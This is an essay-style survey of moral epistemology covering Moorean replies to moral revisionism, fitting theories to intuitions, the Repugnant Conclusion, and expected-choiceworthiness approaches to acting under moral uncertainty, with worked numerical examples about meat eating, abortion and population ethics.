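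Moore asked how anyone could decide "which of the two things it is rational to be most certain of". McPherson suggests five things to compare: how confident people are of each claim, how many people without philosophical training accept it, how many other beliefs would have to change, how well it fits the clearest examples of knowledge, and how easily one could debunk it. Any moral belief is a more debatable example of knowledge than seeing one's own hands, which is among the clearest. On the other four comparisons, some moral judgments do better than others.

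| | "I have hands" | "It is wrong to torture a child for fun" | "It is fine to drink milk" | "It is fine to own slaves" (a planter in 1800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of those who say it | Almost total | Almost total | High | High |
| People who reject it without studying philosophy | Hardly any | Hardly any | Some | Many, including slaves |
| Other beliefs they would have to give up | Nearly everything about the physical world | Much of morality | Some beliefs about animals and food | Some beliefs about race and property |
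| Whether custom or self-interest could explain it | Hardly | Only partly | Quite easily | Very easily |

A defender of slavery could have used Moore's words sincerely, but he would have done badly on three of the four comparisons. He might have replied that slaves were biased or incapable of judging, but then he would have been dismissing the people who knew most about slavery and keeping the opinion of those who profited from it. The claim about milk does better than the claim about slavery, though not nearly as well as the claim about torture. McPherson likewise concludes that Moore's method is promising against the sceptic and much weaker against the vegetarian. McPherson had argued in an earlier paper, *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (2009), that such replies are generally less promising in ethics than against Moore's own targets.

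People who reject an argument because its conclusion seems wrong are sometimes right to do so. A reader of *Le Monde* in 1977 might have had no good answer to the petitioners' point that French courts already held 13-year-olds responsible for crimes. She could still have been far more certain that adults shouldn't have sex with 13-year-olds than that the argument contained no mistake. She would also have passed McPherson's tests fairly well, since she gained nothing from her belief and most people without philosophical training shared it. Someone who never reasoned this way would have to accept any conclusion for which a clever enough speaker could find plausible premises.

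### Fitting a theory to noisy intuitions

Moral theories such as utilitarianism have thousands of implications, and some of them are bound to seem wrong. As Huemer describes the usual understanding of reflective equilibrium, a person who finds such an implication should make the smallest revision that makes her beliefs consistent, taking into account the number and strength of the intuitions she would give up. The result will usually be close to common-sense morality. This is reassuring if common sense is mostly right, but a slave-owning planter who revised his beliefs as little as possible would probably have gone on owning slaves.

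Beckstead proposes treating moral theories like curves that scientists fit to measurements, with intuitions as the measurements. A scientist can always find a complicated curve that passes through every point on a graph, but it will usually predict new points worse than a simple line that misses several, because the complicated curve also fits the errors in the measurements. The more error a person expects in her intuitions, the more she should rely on what made a theory plausible beforehand, which may include its simplicity, and the less it should bother her that the theory conflicts with a few of those intuitions.

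Suppose a person initially thinks a simple theory is 20 times as likely to be true as a complicated rival, partly because people could have invented so many complicated theories. She then tests both on 20 cases. The complicated theory matches her intuitions every time, and the simple one conflicts with them three times.

| How often her intuitions are right | Odds after the test |
|---|---|
| 95% | 343 to 1 for the complicated theory |
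| 80% | About 3 to 1 for the complicated theory |
| 60% | About 6 to 1 for the simple theory |

Each clash divides the simple theory's odds by 19 if her intuitions are right 95% of the time, but by only 1.5 if they are right 60% of the time. Three counterexamples therefore divide the odds by about 6,900 in the first case and about 3.4 in the second.

These figures assume that her errors are independent. Beckstead compares correlated errors to a compass that someone has set to point in roughly one direction, so you learn little more from reading it a hundred times than from reading it once. People often object to utilitarianism that no number of headaches could be as bad as a death, and dozens of variations are easy to invent. If one mistake would affect all of these judgments, they count for little more than one. In the example, if the three clashes were variations of one case and her intuitions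 were right 80% of the time, the odds would be 5 to 1 for the simple theory.

Philosophers sometimes say that a theory can't be more plausible than its least plausible implication. Beckstead agrees that if A implies B, A can't be more probable than B. But if a theory does well everywhere else, that success is evidence that an intuition against it is mistaken. So an intuition that is right 60% of the time doesn't necessarily limit any theory it contradicts to a credence of 40%.

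Beckstead thinks a single counterexample can sometimes defeat a theory. It is most likely to do so if the theory's supporters never intended the implication, the case is unlike those they had in mind, and people already have firm opinions about it. His example is average utilitarianism, on which a population is better if its average well-being is higher. If a million people in hell each have a well-being of −100, adding another million at −90 raises the average to −95, so the theory implies that the larger hell is better. People who liked the theory because they preferred quality to quantity were thinking about good lives and did not realize it implied this.

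The curve-fitting model includes a way to weigh a theory's prior plausibility, but not a way to determine how plausible each theory is to begin with. Simplicity alone seems a poor measure, since "whatever the strongest person wants is right" is a very simple theory. Beckstead lets people's prior probabilities also depend on background knowledge and basic hunches, and he notes that some moral philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin, doubt that simplicity is a guide to moral truth at all. But a person's hunches about theories may come from the same upbringing as her intuitions about cases. If so, relying more on the hunches and less on the intuitions might only replace one unreliable guide with another.

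### Exceptions that fit too well

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers gives a historical example of what goes wrong when a theory follows intuitions too closely. Kant held that one must never treat any person merely as a means, a principle that makes no distinction between men and women. Yet he also accepted that husbands were superior to wives, as did most people around him. Adding a clause about husbands would make the principle fit that opinion. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way, but argues that the resulting theory would be overfitted.

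The added clause makes the theory worse. Nothing in the original principle supports the clause, and anyone willing to add such clauses could make the principle fit any custom. The clause also leads to further errors, since a theory that permits inequality in marriage will tend to permit it in wages and public life. And by changing the theory to fit his neighbours' opinion, Kant would lose the chance to discover from his own principle that the opinion was wrong.

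Exceptions for farm animals can fail in the same way. Someone might hold that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, except when the victim is an animal that people in her country usually eat. This fits her intuitions about dogs and pigs. But it implies that eating dogs would become permissible if enough people in her country did it, which she probably doesn't believe. An exception for creatures without long-term goals would be less arbitrary, but it would also apply to babies.

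Beckstead thinks that people who already value simplicity should give it more weight once they learn how unreliable their intuitions are. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, because a more complicated theory may explain more, and would instead be more selective about which cases a theory has to fit. For Powers, the best cases follow a simple recipe, such as "you can harm one person to save many", and call for the same kind of judgment. The switch and footbridge cases qualify. Powers is less sure about a case of Frances Kamm's in which a trolley and a tractor both threaten the same five people, and diverting the trolley would send it into a bystander whose body would stop the tractor. If a theory implies something strange about that case, it may not need repair.

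A philosopher who can choose which cases count could protect a favourite theory by dismissing every case it gets wrong as too peculiar. Powers admits that some strange cases may matter but offers no general rule for recognising them. It would at least be fairer to decide which cases count before finding out which theory they support.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the Repugnant Conclusion refutes the theories that imply it. The conclusion, which Derek Parfit described and named in 1984, is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger possible population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. It follows directly from total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a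 total of one trillion, while two trillion people at 1 each have a total of two trillion. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, most people find the conclusion highly counterintuitive, and many count it against total utilitarianism.

Rejecting total utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem, because other plausible premises lead to the same place. Parfit constructed one such argument, and Huemer later defended the Repugnant Conclusion with a version like this:

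1. Start with ten billion people at 100. Make them all slightly happier, at 101, and add ten billion other people with good lives at 40. This seems better, since everyone who would have existed anyway gains and the new people are glad to be alive.
2. Now put all twenty billion people at 75. This seems better again, because the total and the average both rise and nobody is worse off than anyone else.
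3. If one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. So twenty billion people at 75 are better than ten billion at 100.

Each proportional repetition of the procedure doubles the population and cuts well-being by a quarter. After 17 rounds, about 1.3 quadrillion people each have a well-being below 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in each of the three principles behind this argument is committed to a credence of at least 0.7 in the Repugnant Conclusion.

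Temkin suggests giving up the third principle, partly because of another series of options. In the first, two people suffer painful electric shocks for nine years. Each later option doubles the number of victims and shortens the shocks by a tenth, and each seems worse than the one before. But the two-hundredth, in which an astronomical number of people each suffer for about a fifth of a second, seems less bad than the first. If both judgments are right, options can get worse at every step without the last being worse than the first. Yet few principles seem more secure than the third, and Huemer puts it among the intuitions he trusts most.

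Other ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion also have counterintuitive implications. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100. If the average is what matters, adding one tormented person at −50 is better than adding ten billion people at 40, because it lowers the average less. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of implication the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) says he thinks the name is unfair but can't see how a view with this implication could be true. He finds it less implausible that each additional good life adds less value than the last and that the total value of such lives has a limit, though he thinks this view also faces strong objections.

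In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al.). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they left open whether avoiding the conclusion is an advantage.

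The signatories had different reasons. Some distrusted the intuition because people can't picture numbers this large, are bad at adding up many small amounts, and may prefer the population in which they imagine themselves living well. People may also hear "barely worth living" as describing a bad life, when by definition it is a good one. Others thought that no real choice would ever involve such populations, or doubted that the idea of a life barely worth living was clear enough to use. Some argued that average utilitarianism, which many people adopt to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, has equally repugnant implications when one adds people to an existing population.

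The twenty-nine signatures are some evidence of expert opinion, but they aren't a survey, since specialists who disagreed had no reason to sign. The arguments about alternative theories support the statement better. If every available theory of population ethics has some implication that seems absurd, such an implication can't be enough to disqualify a theory.

Late in his life, Parfit called his earlier reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion a mistake. "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible," he wrote in 2017, in a passage that Zuber and colleagues quote. This standard would be too strict if applied to every case, since the reader of *Le Monde* could not reject the petition until she had found the flaw in it. It is much more reasonable for populations of a quadrillion, which nobody has ever encountered. The reader also had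 an easy alternative to the petitioners' conclusion, since she could support keeping the law and treating young offenders more gently. But someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to give up one of the principles that lead to it, and so far each way of doing so has led to another conclusion that is hard to believe.

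## How should someone act on a moral conclusion she thinks is probably false?

A driver approaches a blind corner on a quiet road. Probably nobody is crossing on the other side, but she slows down anyway, because slowing down delays her by only a few seconds and she could kill someone if she didn't. The possibility that someone is in the road gives her a reason to slow down, even if she doesn't believe anyone is there.

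Some philosophers think people should treat moral risks in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a post from a careers advice organisation, notes that ethicists already give advice when the facts are in doubt. For example, they can discuss how far to cut carbon emissions without knowing exactly how much the planet will warm. Perhaps they can also advise people who are in doubt about morality. Moral hedging means choosing an option partly because it avoids a wrong that one thinks possible but unlikely. The meat eater would be hedging if she ordered the lentils while still thinking eating meat is probably fine.

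### Expected choiceworthiness

To hedge sensibly, she has to weigh the chance of doing wrong against the cost of avoiding it. MacAskill and colleagues use the word "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its choiceworthiness averaged over moral theories, each weighted by the credence it has. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on,

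EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

where C(T₁) is the person's credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A if that theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, except where the theories don't allow such an average.

Suppose the meat eater thinks there is a 10% chance that eating meat is gravely wrong. If it is, eating meat for a year is a wrong of size 100. Giving up meat for a year would mean a loss of size 1 in pleasure and convenience for her, whether or not eating meat is wrong.

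| | Eating meat is permissible (90%) | Eating meat is gravely wrong (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| Abstain | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose someone has a 10% credence that eating meat is wrong. If it is wrong, the wrong has size 100, and abstaining is a loss of 1 either way. Eating meat then has an expected score of −10 and abstaining scores −1, so she should abstain, although she is 90% sure that she needn't. The two options are equally good when her credence equals the loss from abstaining divided by the size of the wrong. Here that break-even credence is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. If the wrong has size 5, it is 20%. At a credence of 10%, eating meat then scores −0.5 and abstaining still scores −1, so she should eat it.

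How much a person would lose by acting on the conclusion matters as much as the size of the wrong. If a man with several food allergies would lose 20 by giving up meat, his break-even credence is 20% even for a wrong of size 100. He and the meat eater could agree about every moral question and still have good reason to eat differently.

She can also hedge partially. Suppose that, if eating meat is wrong, eating all her usual meat is a wrong of size 5, and eating less is proportionally less wrong. Giving up the easier half would make her worse off by 0.2, and giving up the other half would make her worse off by a further 0.8. If her credence that eating meat is wrong is 10%, eating all of it scores −0.5, giving up the easier half scores −0.45 (−0.25 for the remaining risk and −0.2 for her loss), and giving up all of it scores −1. So she should give up the easier half.

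If Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally, she could choose the risotto without any calculation. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that real choices are almost never like hers. If there is no moral reason against eating meat, the pleasure of eating it is a reason in its favour, which makes a vegetarian meal slightly worse. Nearly everyone who hedges against moral error therefore has to give something up.

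### Acting on the likeliest theory

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a simpler rule, the favourite-theory view, that one should act on the moral theory one thinks most likely to be true. Under this rule, the meat eater may go on eating meat, since she is 90% sure it is permissible. The rule is easy to use because she needn't decide how wrong eating meat would be if it were wrong. But a driver who followed a similar rule about facts would speed round the corner because she thought the road was probably clear.

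The rule also makes a person's choice depend on how finely she divides up her theories. Suppose she has 40% credence in a theory that condemns eating meat, and 25%, 20% and 15% in three theories that permit it. Her favourite theory condemns eating meat, though she thinks it is probably fine. She then notices that the 40% is split equally between two theories, one about pain and one about killing. Without learning anything new about animals, she now has a favourite theory that permits eating meat.

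Lockhart proposed choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible, a rule that doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the theories. But like the favourite-theory view, it doesn't account for how much is at stake. Abstaining from meat is almost certainly permissible, so under this rule she would have to abstain even if her credence that eating meat is wrong were 0.001 and abstaining made her miserable.

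MacAskill and colleagues show why that matters with the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Susan can give Anne the whole vial, which would restore her to half of full health, or give it all to Charlotte, which would cure her completely. If Susan splits it, each will have slightly less than half of full health. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

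| | Chimpanzees count for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzees count fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, because another option is better under each. Someone who follows a single theory will therefore never split it, nor will someone who chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Yet splitting it seems to be the only choice that isn't reckless, since each alternative risks a very serious wrong to avoid a very slight one.

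### Comparing stakes across theories

Susan's sums work because both theories measure welfare and give Anne's welfare the same value. Many theories have much less in common. Suppose someone could save five people by pushing one in front of a train. A utilitarian thinks it is wrong not to push, and a follower of Kant thinks it is wrong to push. To calculate expected choiceworthiness, a person torn between these views has to know whether letting the five die is as bad on the first view as killing the one is on the second.

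Moral theories may not determine how their stakes compare with those of other theories. A theory might imply that the difference in wrongness between murder and theft is 50 times the difference between theft and a white lie. Multiplying all of that theory's numbers by ten preserves this ratio, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the ratios between temperature differences. Both sets of numbers represent the same theory, but the larger numbers give it ten times as much influence on expected choiceworthiness. The "100" in the meat calculation therefore depends on a choice of scale that the case against meat doesn't determine.

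Andrew Sepielli proposed in 2009 using judgments the theories share to set a common scale. Suppose both of the meat eater's theories condemn breaking promises, and on the stricter theory a year of eating meat is as bad as ten broken promises. If a broken promise has size 10 on both theories, a year of eating meat has size 100 on the stricter one. Suppose also that killing a person is 100 times as bad as breaking a promise on the permissive theory, and 1,000 times as bad on the stricter one. If she matches the theories on killing instead, giving it size 1,000 on both, a broken promise has size 1 on the stricter theory and a year of eating meat has size 10. Her break-even credence is then roughly ten times as high. Sepielli abandoned the proposal in 2010 because shared judgments can give inconsistent results in this way, a problem MacAskill also pointed out in 2014.

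Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that people could work backwards from cases where they are confident how a morally uncertain person should act. If the meat eater is sure that abstaining would be reasonable at a 20% credence that eating meat is wrong, and that eating meat would be reasonable at a 2% credence, then the wrong must be between 5 and 50 times as large as the burden of abstaining. This narrows the range, but she must already know some of the answers she wanted from the calculation.

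Another approach is to give every theory equal influence by adjusting the values it assigns to options so that they have the same variance, a measure of spread. With only two options, this makes the difference between them the same size on both theories, so she always follows the theory she thinks more likely and never hedges. If the adjustment covers a much wider range of choices, the result also depends on how much is at stake in those other choices under each theory. Some theories only rank options from best to worst, with no measure of how much better one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues treat these theories as voters and weight each vote by how likely she thinks the theory is.

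None of these methods works for every pair of theories, but the comparison is easier for eating meat than for Kantianism and utilitarianism, because the meat eater already thinks it is wrong to hurt dogs for trivial reasons. She can ask how wrong it would be to treat dogs as farmers treat pigs. If pigs matter as much as dogs, treating pigs that way is equally wrong. This gives her a rough estimate of how wrong it is to cause animals pain, but not of how wrong it is to kill them painlessly.

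She may be unsure which comparison is correct, and could average those too. If she thinks it equally likely that eating meat has size 100 and that it has size 5, its average size is 52.5, and her break-even credence is about 2%. The larger figure largely determines the result. MacAskill finds this plausible to some extent, but worries about letting a high-stakes comparison decide the matter when its credence is very small. (Tiny credences in vast stakes raise a problem of their own.)

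### Abortion, and MacAskill's warning

The same reasoning applies to abortion. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that a fetus has no right to life, and that if it does have one, abortion is a wrong of size 1,000. Having an abortion scores −50, which is 5% of −1,000. She should continue the pregnancy and give the child up for adoption if doing so scores −20, but have the abortion if it scores −100. In his 2011 paper on moral risk, Moller concluded that most people in her position have a moral reason to avoid abortion, "probably not a weak one". Lockhart went further and held that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in the vast majority of cases. Pope John Paul II argued that the mere probability that abortion kills a person would justify prohibiting it absolutely.

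Moller didn't think his argument supported a ban on abortion. A legislator who bans abortion risks wronging every woman who would otherwise have chosen one, so neither banning nor allowing it is morally safe. A woman considering an abortion may not have a safe option either. If people have serious duties to themselves, she could do wrong by accepting great harm to her own life for the sake of a fetus that turns out to have no rights.

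MacAskill warns that people have drawn conclusions about abortion and meat from moral uncertainty too quickly, because they have considered each issue by itself. A person's doubts about one moral question can change what she should do about another. For example, someone who gives some credence to Singer's conclusion about famine may think that any money she spends on herself could have saved a life. In 2016 it cost about $3,200 to do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A vegetarian diet that costs an extra $1.53 a week would cost about that much extra over 40 years. Someone who chooses the diet because it seems morally safe may therefore still risk doing wrong by not donating the money.

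MacAskill argues that even if vegetarian food is usually cheaper, someone willing to eat anything can always choose the cheapest food, which will sometimes include meat. This is true but affects few people, because hardly anyone eats whatever is cheapest and gives the savings to charity. If a meat eater would spend the extra $1.53 on wine, she doesn't save anyone by continuing to eat meat.

Doubts about population ethics matter too. Total utilitarianism implies that it is good to create animals whose lives are worth living. If some beef cattle have such lives, buying beef helps to create more of them. This argument doesn't support buying eggs from hens whose lives are miserable. For a pregnant woman, total utilitarianism counts both the happiness of the child she might have and the good that the money needed to raise the child could do for people who already exist. She can't leave these considerations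 out of the average just because they complicate it.

MacAskill's other criticism is that a person can reasonably compare the stakes in several ways, and may get a different answer from each. Neither criticism refutes the case for hedging about meat or abortion. But a person can't justify hedging just by observing that the practice might be wrong and, if so, is very wrong.

MacAskill also thinks moral uncertainty has much wider implications than its defenders had noticed, including for how much people may favour their friends. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a friend's welfare counts the same as a stranger's and 20% sure that it counts double. On average, the friend's welfare counts 1.2 times as much as the stranger's. If she can give either of them the same benefit, she should give it to her friend, although she thinks morality is probably impartial.

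### Martha's steak

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the comparison with the driver and contrasts two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has read the relevant biology and philosophy and concluded that eating steak is permissible, though she still has some doubt. Weatherson stipulates that the bottle does contain sweetener, that Martha is right about steak, and that each woman has a safe alternative. He thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but not wrong for Martha to eat the steak.

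Carla knows that the people who will eat the cake matter, but she doesn't know whether she would be poisoning them. Martha knows what happened to the cow and doubts only how much it matters. Weatherson thinks only doubts like Carla's change what a person should do. On this view, if eating meat is wrong, Martha should refuse the steak however sure she is that it's fine, but the mere possibility that it is wrong gives her no additional reason to refuse it.

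Weatherson's first argument is against the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle. She is also almost sure that steak is permissible, completely sure that tofu is, and aware of both. The principle then implies that steak is wrong for her, so she can't still be almost sure that it's permissible. Anyone who accepted the principle would have to be certain one way or the other about every such choice, which is absurd when the questions are hard.

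Weatherson's second argument concerns people's own good. A man's colleague thinks that only love and the appreciation of beauty make a life go well. The man thinks this is probably wrong, and art doesn't move him. He could visit a gallery on his way home, but he takes a slightly shorter route. If doubts about value worked like doubts about arsenic, he would be irrational to risk losing a great good to save a few minutes. Weatherson thinks he is perfectly rational, because it would be odd to visit the gallery for the sake of his welfare, whatever that turns out to be, and not for anything he enjoys or values.

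Weatherson thinks a person who hedges has a similarly odd motive. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the happiness of their friends and children. Someone who cares only about doing what is right, whatever that is, has what Smith calls a fetish. A good person pulls a drowning child from a river because the child needs help. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests over her dinner, and Weatherson thinks she needn't, since steak is in fact permissible. If she refused the steak only to hedge, she would be acting out of concern for morality as such.

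Moller had offered an example that seems to favour hedging. The dean of a medical school can choose between two research plans, one of which involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think the other plan is permissible, but four think the plan with less paperwork would be a moral catastrophe. It seems terrible for him to choose that plan just to save some paperwork. Weatherson agrees but gives a different explanation. The four members may know something about the plan's effects that the dean doesn't, in which case choosing it would be a risk like Carla's. But if he knows every effect of both plans, and the four object only because they accept Kant's ethics, Weatherson thinks he should ignore them.

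### The father who doubts that women should drive

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which hedging seems clearly wrong. Bob has taught his son to drive and has promised to teach the boy's twin sister, Sue. He has recently been listening to a speaker who says that women shouldn't drive and that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speaker makes no claims about women's eyesight or intelligence, and Bob knows that women can drive as well as men. He is 90% sure that he should keep his promise and 10% sure that the speaker is right.

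Suppose breaking the promise is a wrong of size 5, and teaching Sue is a wrong of size 100 if the speaker is right. Teaching her then scores −10 and refusing scores −4.5, so by this scoring Bob should refuse. Harman thinks this is clearly false. Bob would be treating his daughter worse than his son because she is female, and she could reasonably resent it even if she knew he was only being cautious.

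A defender of hedging could say that 5 is too small for the wrong of refusing to teach Sue. If that wrong has size 12, refusing scores −10.8 and Bob should teach her. But Harman points out that the speaker's view could be more extreme. If teaching a woman to drive had size 1,000 on that view, the calculation would again favour refusing. However serious the wrong to Sue is, a sufficiently extreme version of the speaker's view would outweigh it at a credence of 10%.

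Hedging seems much more attractive in Harman's case of Bernard, an American slaveholder in the early 1800s. Bernard is 90% sure that he is required to beat slaves who don't work hard enough, and 10% sure that beating them is deeply wrong. He shouldn't beat them, and Harman thinks this is because he knows they are captives whom he forces to work without pay, and because beating them is in fact wrong. His 10% credence is irrelevant, since he still ought not to beat them even if he has heard no abolitionist speeches and has no doubts.

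Harman calls her form of externalism actualism because it holds that what a person should do depends on which moral theory is actually true. On her view, even justified moral beliefs usually make no difference to what a person should do. Her main argument is that the view that people should hedge would excuse those who do terrible things while certain they are right. Whether moral ignorance excuses anyone is a separate dispute. She also compares acting with reasoning. In her example, Mary uses a bad way of reasoning that she thinks is good, and reaches a conclusion that her evidence doesn't support. Her belief that the method is good doesn't justify the conclusion. Similarly, Harman argues, believing that an act is required doesn't make it something one should do.

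### Is it wrong to care about doing right?

MacAskill and colleagues answer Weatherson's first argument by distinguishing two senses of "ought". When Susan decides that she ought to split the drug, she doesn't become more confident in a moral theory on which splitting it is best. She still thinks that splitting it is slightly wrong, whichever theory is true. So what she ought to do given her doubts must differ from what she ought to do according to the true theory. Likewise, Martha can think it is inappropriate to risk eating steak while remaining almost sure that eating it is permissible.

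They also suppose that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she concluded about chimpanzees after long reflection. It seems obvious that she should pay. But if she ought to do whatever is in fact right, paying is a mistake, because it would be slightly better to give the drug to the right patient and keep the $5.

They also doubt that it is a fetish to care about right and wrong. Suppose a person can press either of two buttons and knows only that, on one moral theory, pressing either is right, and on another, pressing the second is wrong. A conscientious person would press the first. She doesn't know whom the buttons affect, so she can't be acting out of concern for anyone in particular, but her motive seems decent. People can care about doing right as well as about honesty and their friends. Someone who came to believe that an act was wrong but didn't begin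 to care about what made it wrong would be lacking something.

Weatherson accepts that a person can decently avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might break the golden rule. That concession matters for eating meat, because a woman who is unsure whether pigs count morally may refuse bacon because of what happened to the pig, without thinking about morality as such. Like a vegetarian, she is concerned about the pig, though perhaps less strongly.

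Weatherson would reply that she may have no such concern, because what people value doesn't always change with their credences. He adapts an example from Lara Buchak. Annie values her close relationship with her brother, Jack, but would not value it if he had done something horrible. When she receives evidence that makes it slightly more likely that he has, she goes on valuing the relationship exactly as much as before. That seems right in Jack's case. Even so, a small doubt can affect what people do without changing how they feel. If a stranger asked her to leave her children alone with him, the same evidence might be a good reason to refuse.

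### The best try

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies to Harman that someone who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know which option that is, can only make her best try. He argues that Harman's view doesn't identify that best try, because a person who is unsure which moral theory is true can't act on the instruction to follow the true one. Sepielli suspects that Harman's supporters, like everyone else, consider how likely different moral views are to be true when they face a serious moral decision.

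Sepielli agrees that Bob should teach Sue to drive. He says that a person who hedges follows a rule about how likely a moral claim is, not how likely she thinks it is. Similarly, people normally follow rules such as "if it's raining, take an umbrella", not "if you believe it's raining, take an umbrella". Sepielli thinks the chance that women have a "proper role" that excludes driving is about zero, because morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy. So taking moral risk into account correctly does not favour refusing to teach Sue, whatever Bob believes.

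This avoids Harman's conclusion, but it doesn't help Bob much. Sepielli acknowledges that the probability of zero is his own judgment. If Bob tries to follow the same rule, he will use the figure that seems right to him, 10%, and refuse. The calculation can't correct a bad credence, so Bob has to notice that he has no good reason for his, perhaps by asking whom a woman wrongs by driving.

Sepielli also has to give up the idea that there is always a single answer to what a person should do, all things considered. He distinguishes what is right given the true moral theory and the likely facts from what is right given how likely each moral theory is to be true. When the two conflict, he thinks neither overrides the other. He argues that this never leaves anyone unable to decide, because someone who is certain of a theory can follow it and anyone else can only act on the probabilities.

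### Doubts about hedging itself

Weatherson raises the further problem that people who accept that moral uncertainty matters still disagree about what to do about it. He describes a woman choosing among options who divides her credence among three theories, X, Y and Z. In his example, negative numbers represent wrongs.

| Option | X (50%) | Y (10%) | Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected choiceworthiness |
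|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

In one example, someone must choose among four options. Lockhart's rule ranks B first and D last, while expected choiceworthiness does the reverse. She can't decide which rule is correct, so she avoids anything that either ranks last and picks C, which neither favours. A is in fact the right option, but she thinks it's horrible. Weatherson concludes that every theory must at some point judge people by a standard they may sincerely reject, so he thinks that standard might as well be about what is really valuable rather than a technical rule for handling doubt.

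Sepielli replies that a person can become sure what to do without becoming sure which rule is correct. Suppose the meat eater thinks she should probably hedge but gives some credence to the favourite-theory view. If she follows the rule she thinks is more likely to be correct, she will hedge. If she weighs the two rules by what is at stake on each, and the stakes are similar, she will also hedge. Sepielli admits that such agreement is harder when there are many options and theories, but someone deciding about meat usually considers a few options, such as eating it or not.

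### Recklessness by degrees

Field argues in *Recklessness and Uncertainty* that moral and factual risks work the same way, and that Martha's steak only seems to show otherwise. People often take small risks for pleasure. Amber drives to an art gallery despite a small chance that she will kill someone on the way, and most people think this is permissible. If Martha may eat the steak, it could be because her risk is also acceptable. Or perhaps she shouldn't eat it, but the mistake is too slight to blame her for, and people are confusing blamelessness with permission.

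Field tests these explanations by changing the case. If Martha is deciding whether to eat animal products for the rest of her life, much more is at stake, and it is less clear that she may ignore her doubts. Having the steak seems more reckless if she is much less sure that meat is permissible and suspects herself of wishful thinking. It also seems more reckless if she is as sure as before but has never bothered to read anything about the question and relies on the fact that everyone around her eats meat. People would judge a driver in a similar way, by how likely a crash was, how bad it would be, and whether she had looked.

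Weatherson's supporters can also cite Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape slavery although he believes this is stealing and therefore wrong. If it is reckless to do something that might be wrong, it should be even worse to do something one firmly believes is wrong, yet most people admire Huck. Field replies that they admire him for seeing Jim's humanity, not for ignoring his conscience. She imagines that Huck has a cousin, Tuck, who shares his beliefs but frees a slave only to spite the owner. Few people would admire Tuck. Field thinks Huck would deserve even more praise if he had known he was doing right.

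Another worry is that habitual hedging would stop people from challenging bad customs. If Rosa Parks had treated the opinions of respected people around her as strong evidence that she might be wrong, she might never have defied segregation. Field answers that communities with false moral views are rarely free of bias, so their disagreement need not make a well-supported belief much less credible. She contrasts Parks with Martin, who picks up racist opinions from internet forums and shouts at his Turkish neighbours. Martin also defies the people around him but, unlike Parks, lacks good evidence for his view.

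Field's appeal to evidence would probably also help with Bob, since a few speeches about women's place are poor evidence that Sue shouldn't drive. But suppose a man grew up in an isolated village where every trustworthy person he knew told him that it was gravely wrong for women to drive, and that this evidence justified a 10% credence that they were right. If the stakes were high enough, anyone who thinks that justified moral doubts matter would have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that he would be right to refuse to teach his daughter to drive, at least in the sense of "right" that takes his doubt into account. Harman would still say that he should teach her.

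Harman and Weatherson also have to accept the uncomfortable result that Susan's doubt, however honest, can't make it right to split the drug. If chimpanzees matter as much as people, she should give Charlotte the whole vial and let Anne die, although she thinks it equally likely that Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing. If chimpanzees count for nothing, she should give all of it to Anne. Weatherson also has to explain what is wrong with a man who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway, when it turns out to be permissible. Weatherson calls the man a hypocrite whose willingness to do what he thinks is wrong for a tastier lunch reveals a bad character. On this view, Martha is not a hypocrite, because she merely has doubts.

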